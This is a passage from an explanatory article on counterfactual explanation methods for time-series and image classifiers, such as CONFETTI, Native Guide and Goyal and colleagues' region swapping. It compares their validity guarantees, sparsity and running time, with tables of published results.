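This can happen even when a suitable example exists. In the lender's files, with k = 2 and θ = 0.6, the two nearest approved applicants are C and B, with scores of 0.51 and 0.56, so both fail. D has a score of 0.67 and would pass, but the program never checks it. Applying the threshold to the whole candidate set before looking for the nearest example would make the search complete again.

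Next, CONFETTI averages the neighbour's activation map over the channels and finds the two-step segment with the highest total. It copies this segment into the query in all channels and widens it until the probability of the neighbour's class reaches θ. This always succeeds, because a segment widened to the full length turns the query into the neighbour, whose probability for that class is already at least θ. If θ is above 0.5, the classifier also assigns the edited series to that class, since no other class can have a higher probability.

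In the last stage, CONFETTI chooses which values inside the segment to keep from the neighbour. A segment with 10 time steps and 6 channels has 60 values, and there are about 10¹⁸ ways to choose among them. CONFETTI searches with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of choices, combines and randomly alters them, and favours those with higher confidence, fewer changes and a smaller distance. If it finds a choice that reaches θ, it tries a shorter segment, and otherwise a longer one. The user sets a weight α to balance confidence against sparsity when the program picks the final answer.

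#### How it performed

Paredes Cetina and colleagues tested it on seven datasets with 30 to 207 time steps, 2 to 24 channels and 4 to 25 classes. They compared it with three other methods that also draw on stored series. CoMTE swaps whole channels with the neighbour's, SETS swaps characteristic segments, and TSEvo uses an evolutionary search. These are the averages for one of their two networks, with α = 0.5 for CONFETTI:

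| Method | Coverage | Valid | Values left unchanged | L1 distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 100% | 93% | 54% | 284 | 341 s |
| SETS | 94% | 77% | 2% | 924 | 84 s |
| TSEvo | 100% | 80% | 1% | 955 | 8,625 s |
| CONFETTI, θ = 0.51 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 112 | 200 s |
| CONFETTI, θ = 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 146 | 224 s |

(Coverage here only means that a method returned something, valid or not.)

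The results for the other network were similar, except that CONFETTI was slightly slower than CoMTE. All methods scored 0.99 for plausibility, so that measure doesn't help to choose between them.

CoMTE's sparsity is low because it swaps whole channels. The Libras dataset has only two channels, so swapping one changes half of the values and swapping both changes all. CoMTE left 25% of the values unchanged there on average, so it must have swapped both channels for about half of the queries. CONFETTI left 79% unchanged.

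The 100% coverage depends on the classifier as well as the method. Every query had a neighbour that passed even at θ = 0.95, which requires a very confident network. With the lender's network, no neighbour would pass at that threshold.

Paredes Cetina and colleagues also ran a version for networks that don't provide activation maps. This version skips the widening stage and searches only segments up to half the length of the series, so it can never fall back on the whole neighbour. Its coverage on one network was 99.4% instead of 100%.

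### How often other methods fail to change the class

Schlegel and Seidl rate whole families of methods in their survey. They base the ratings on published results and their own judgement, not on a common test:

| Family | Validity | Coherence over time | Sparsity | Realism | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on stored examples | medium to high | high | medium to high | high | medium |
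| Optimisation | high | low to medium | low | low to medium | low |
| Evolutionary | high | high | high | medium to high | high |

The methods based on stored examples get the lowest rating for validity. Schlegel and Seidl explain that the success of these methods depends on having suitable neighbours in the target class, and this depends partly on how well the stored examples cover that class. Some of the methods also lose the guarantee of validity because they never return the whole neighbour.

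*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports how often five methods changed the class on 13 datasets. Info-CELS often came close to 100% but fell below 70% on some datasets, as did TimeX, which uses optimisation to pull the series towards an average of others. Glacier, which searches in an autoencoder's compressed representation, never changed the class on some datasets. Info-CELS could have avoided its failures by returning a valid neighbour whenever the blend didn't change the class.

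Li and colleagues train a separate network to produce counterfactuals. The network receives a compressed version of the query and outputs a change to it. During training, it gets a reward of 1 if the classifier assigns the result to the target class and 0 otherwise. The method succeeded for 95% of queries on average and for at least about 80% on every dataset. After training, it needs only milliseconds per query, so training it is worthwhile when there are thousands of series to explain. Its counterfactuals were farther from the query in L1 and L2 distance than those of Info-CELS, TimeX and Wachter's method. Li and colleagues didn't test Native Guide or the plain neighbour.

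#### Pieces from several recordings

Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, tested counterfactual methods on recordings of six hand movements by 34 volunteers wearing a sensor glove. They trained a classifier for each of the 15 pairs of movements and tried to turn typical examples of one movement into the other. Gradient-based edits reached almost any class but left the range of realistic data. Edits that copied real segments mostly stayed within that range but failed for some pairs, such as turning a fingertip-touching movement into the handling of a clothes peg.

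The proof for Native Guide doesn't cover these copying methods, because they look for a separate neighbour for each segment and smooth the joins. Even if they replaced every segment, the result would combine parts of several recordings into a series that the network has never classified. Copying real segments doesn't ensure a realistic result either, as one of the two methods produced oscillations that no finger joint could make.

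Zaidi and colleagues also report that pairs of movements the classifier separated more accurately tended to be harder to turn into each other, with a rank correlation of −0.37. With only 15 pairs, the correlation could easily be due to chance.

### Replacing parts of an image

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used the idea of copying parts on images a year before Native Guide. In its example, a network classifies a photo of a bird as a crested auklet, and the user wants to know why it isn't a red-faced cormorant. The method takes a second photo that the network classifies as a cormorant and looks for the fewest regions to copy into the first photo to change its classification to cormorant. In this example, it copies the beak.

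They don't copy pixels. Instead, they split the network into two parts. The first part turns the image into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes one area, and the second part turns the grid into a decision. The program replaces cells of the auklet's grid with cells of the cormorant's:

1. Try every cell of the cormorant's grid in every position of the auklet's grid.
2. Keep the replacement that most increases the probability of "cormorant".
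3. Repeat with the remaining cells until the decision changes.

On a 7 × 7 grid, the first round needs 49 × 49 = 2,401 runs of the second part of the network. Goyal and colleagues' faster version, which uses gradients, found the same solution in 80% of cases on bird photos. A cell can move to any position, so the two birds don't have to line up. This avoids the problem Native Guide has with shifted series.

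People learning to tell bird species apart did better when they saw these explanations as well as example photos, so the highlighted regions seem useful to people.

#### Is the edited image valid?

Copying every cell into its original position gives the cormorant's own grid, which the network classifies as a cormorant. If the cells are copied to different positions, copying them all is certain to work only when their order doesn't affect the output of the second part of the network. The guarantee holds if that part averages over the grid before classifying and the program uses each cormorant cell exactly once.

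Even then, the guarantee covers only the edited grid, not an edited photo. Each cell depends on a larger area of the image than the region it stands for, so pasting the cormorant's beak onto the auklet photo also changes the neighbouring cells. The edges of the pasted region may produce patterns of their own. The network could still classify the result as an auklet. To guarantee a valid photo, a program would have to paste pixels step by step, running the whole network after each step, until the class changes or the photo has become the cormorant photo.

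#### Later work on images

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, require a region and its replacement to show the same part of the object, so that a beak can't replace a wing. They also take regions from several photos, which lets them change the decision with fewer replacements. On three image datasets, their explanations matched parts 27% more consistently than those of a competing method and took about a tenth of the time. But with several source photos, replacing every region no longer produces a single stored example, so the program would need one of those photos as a fallback.

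More recent methods create the new content instead of copying it. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) describes a method in which the user marks a region and a generative model, guided by the classifier, fills it in, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. This makes it easy to test whether a particular part matters. But if the user marks only the sky behind the bird, there may be no way to fill it in that changes the network's decision.
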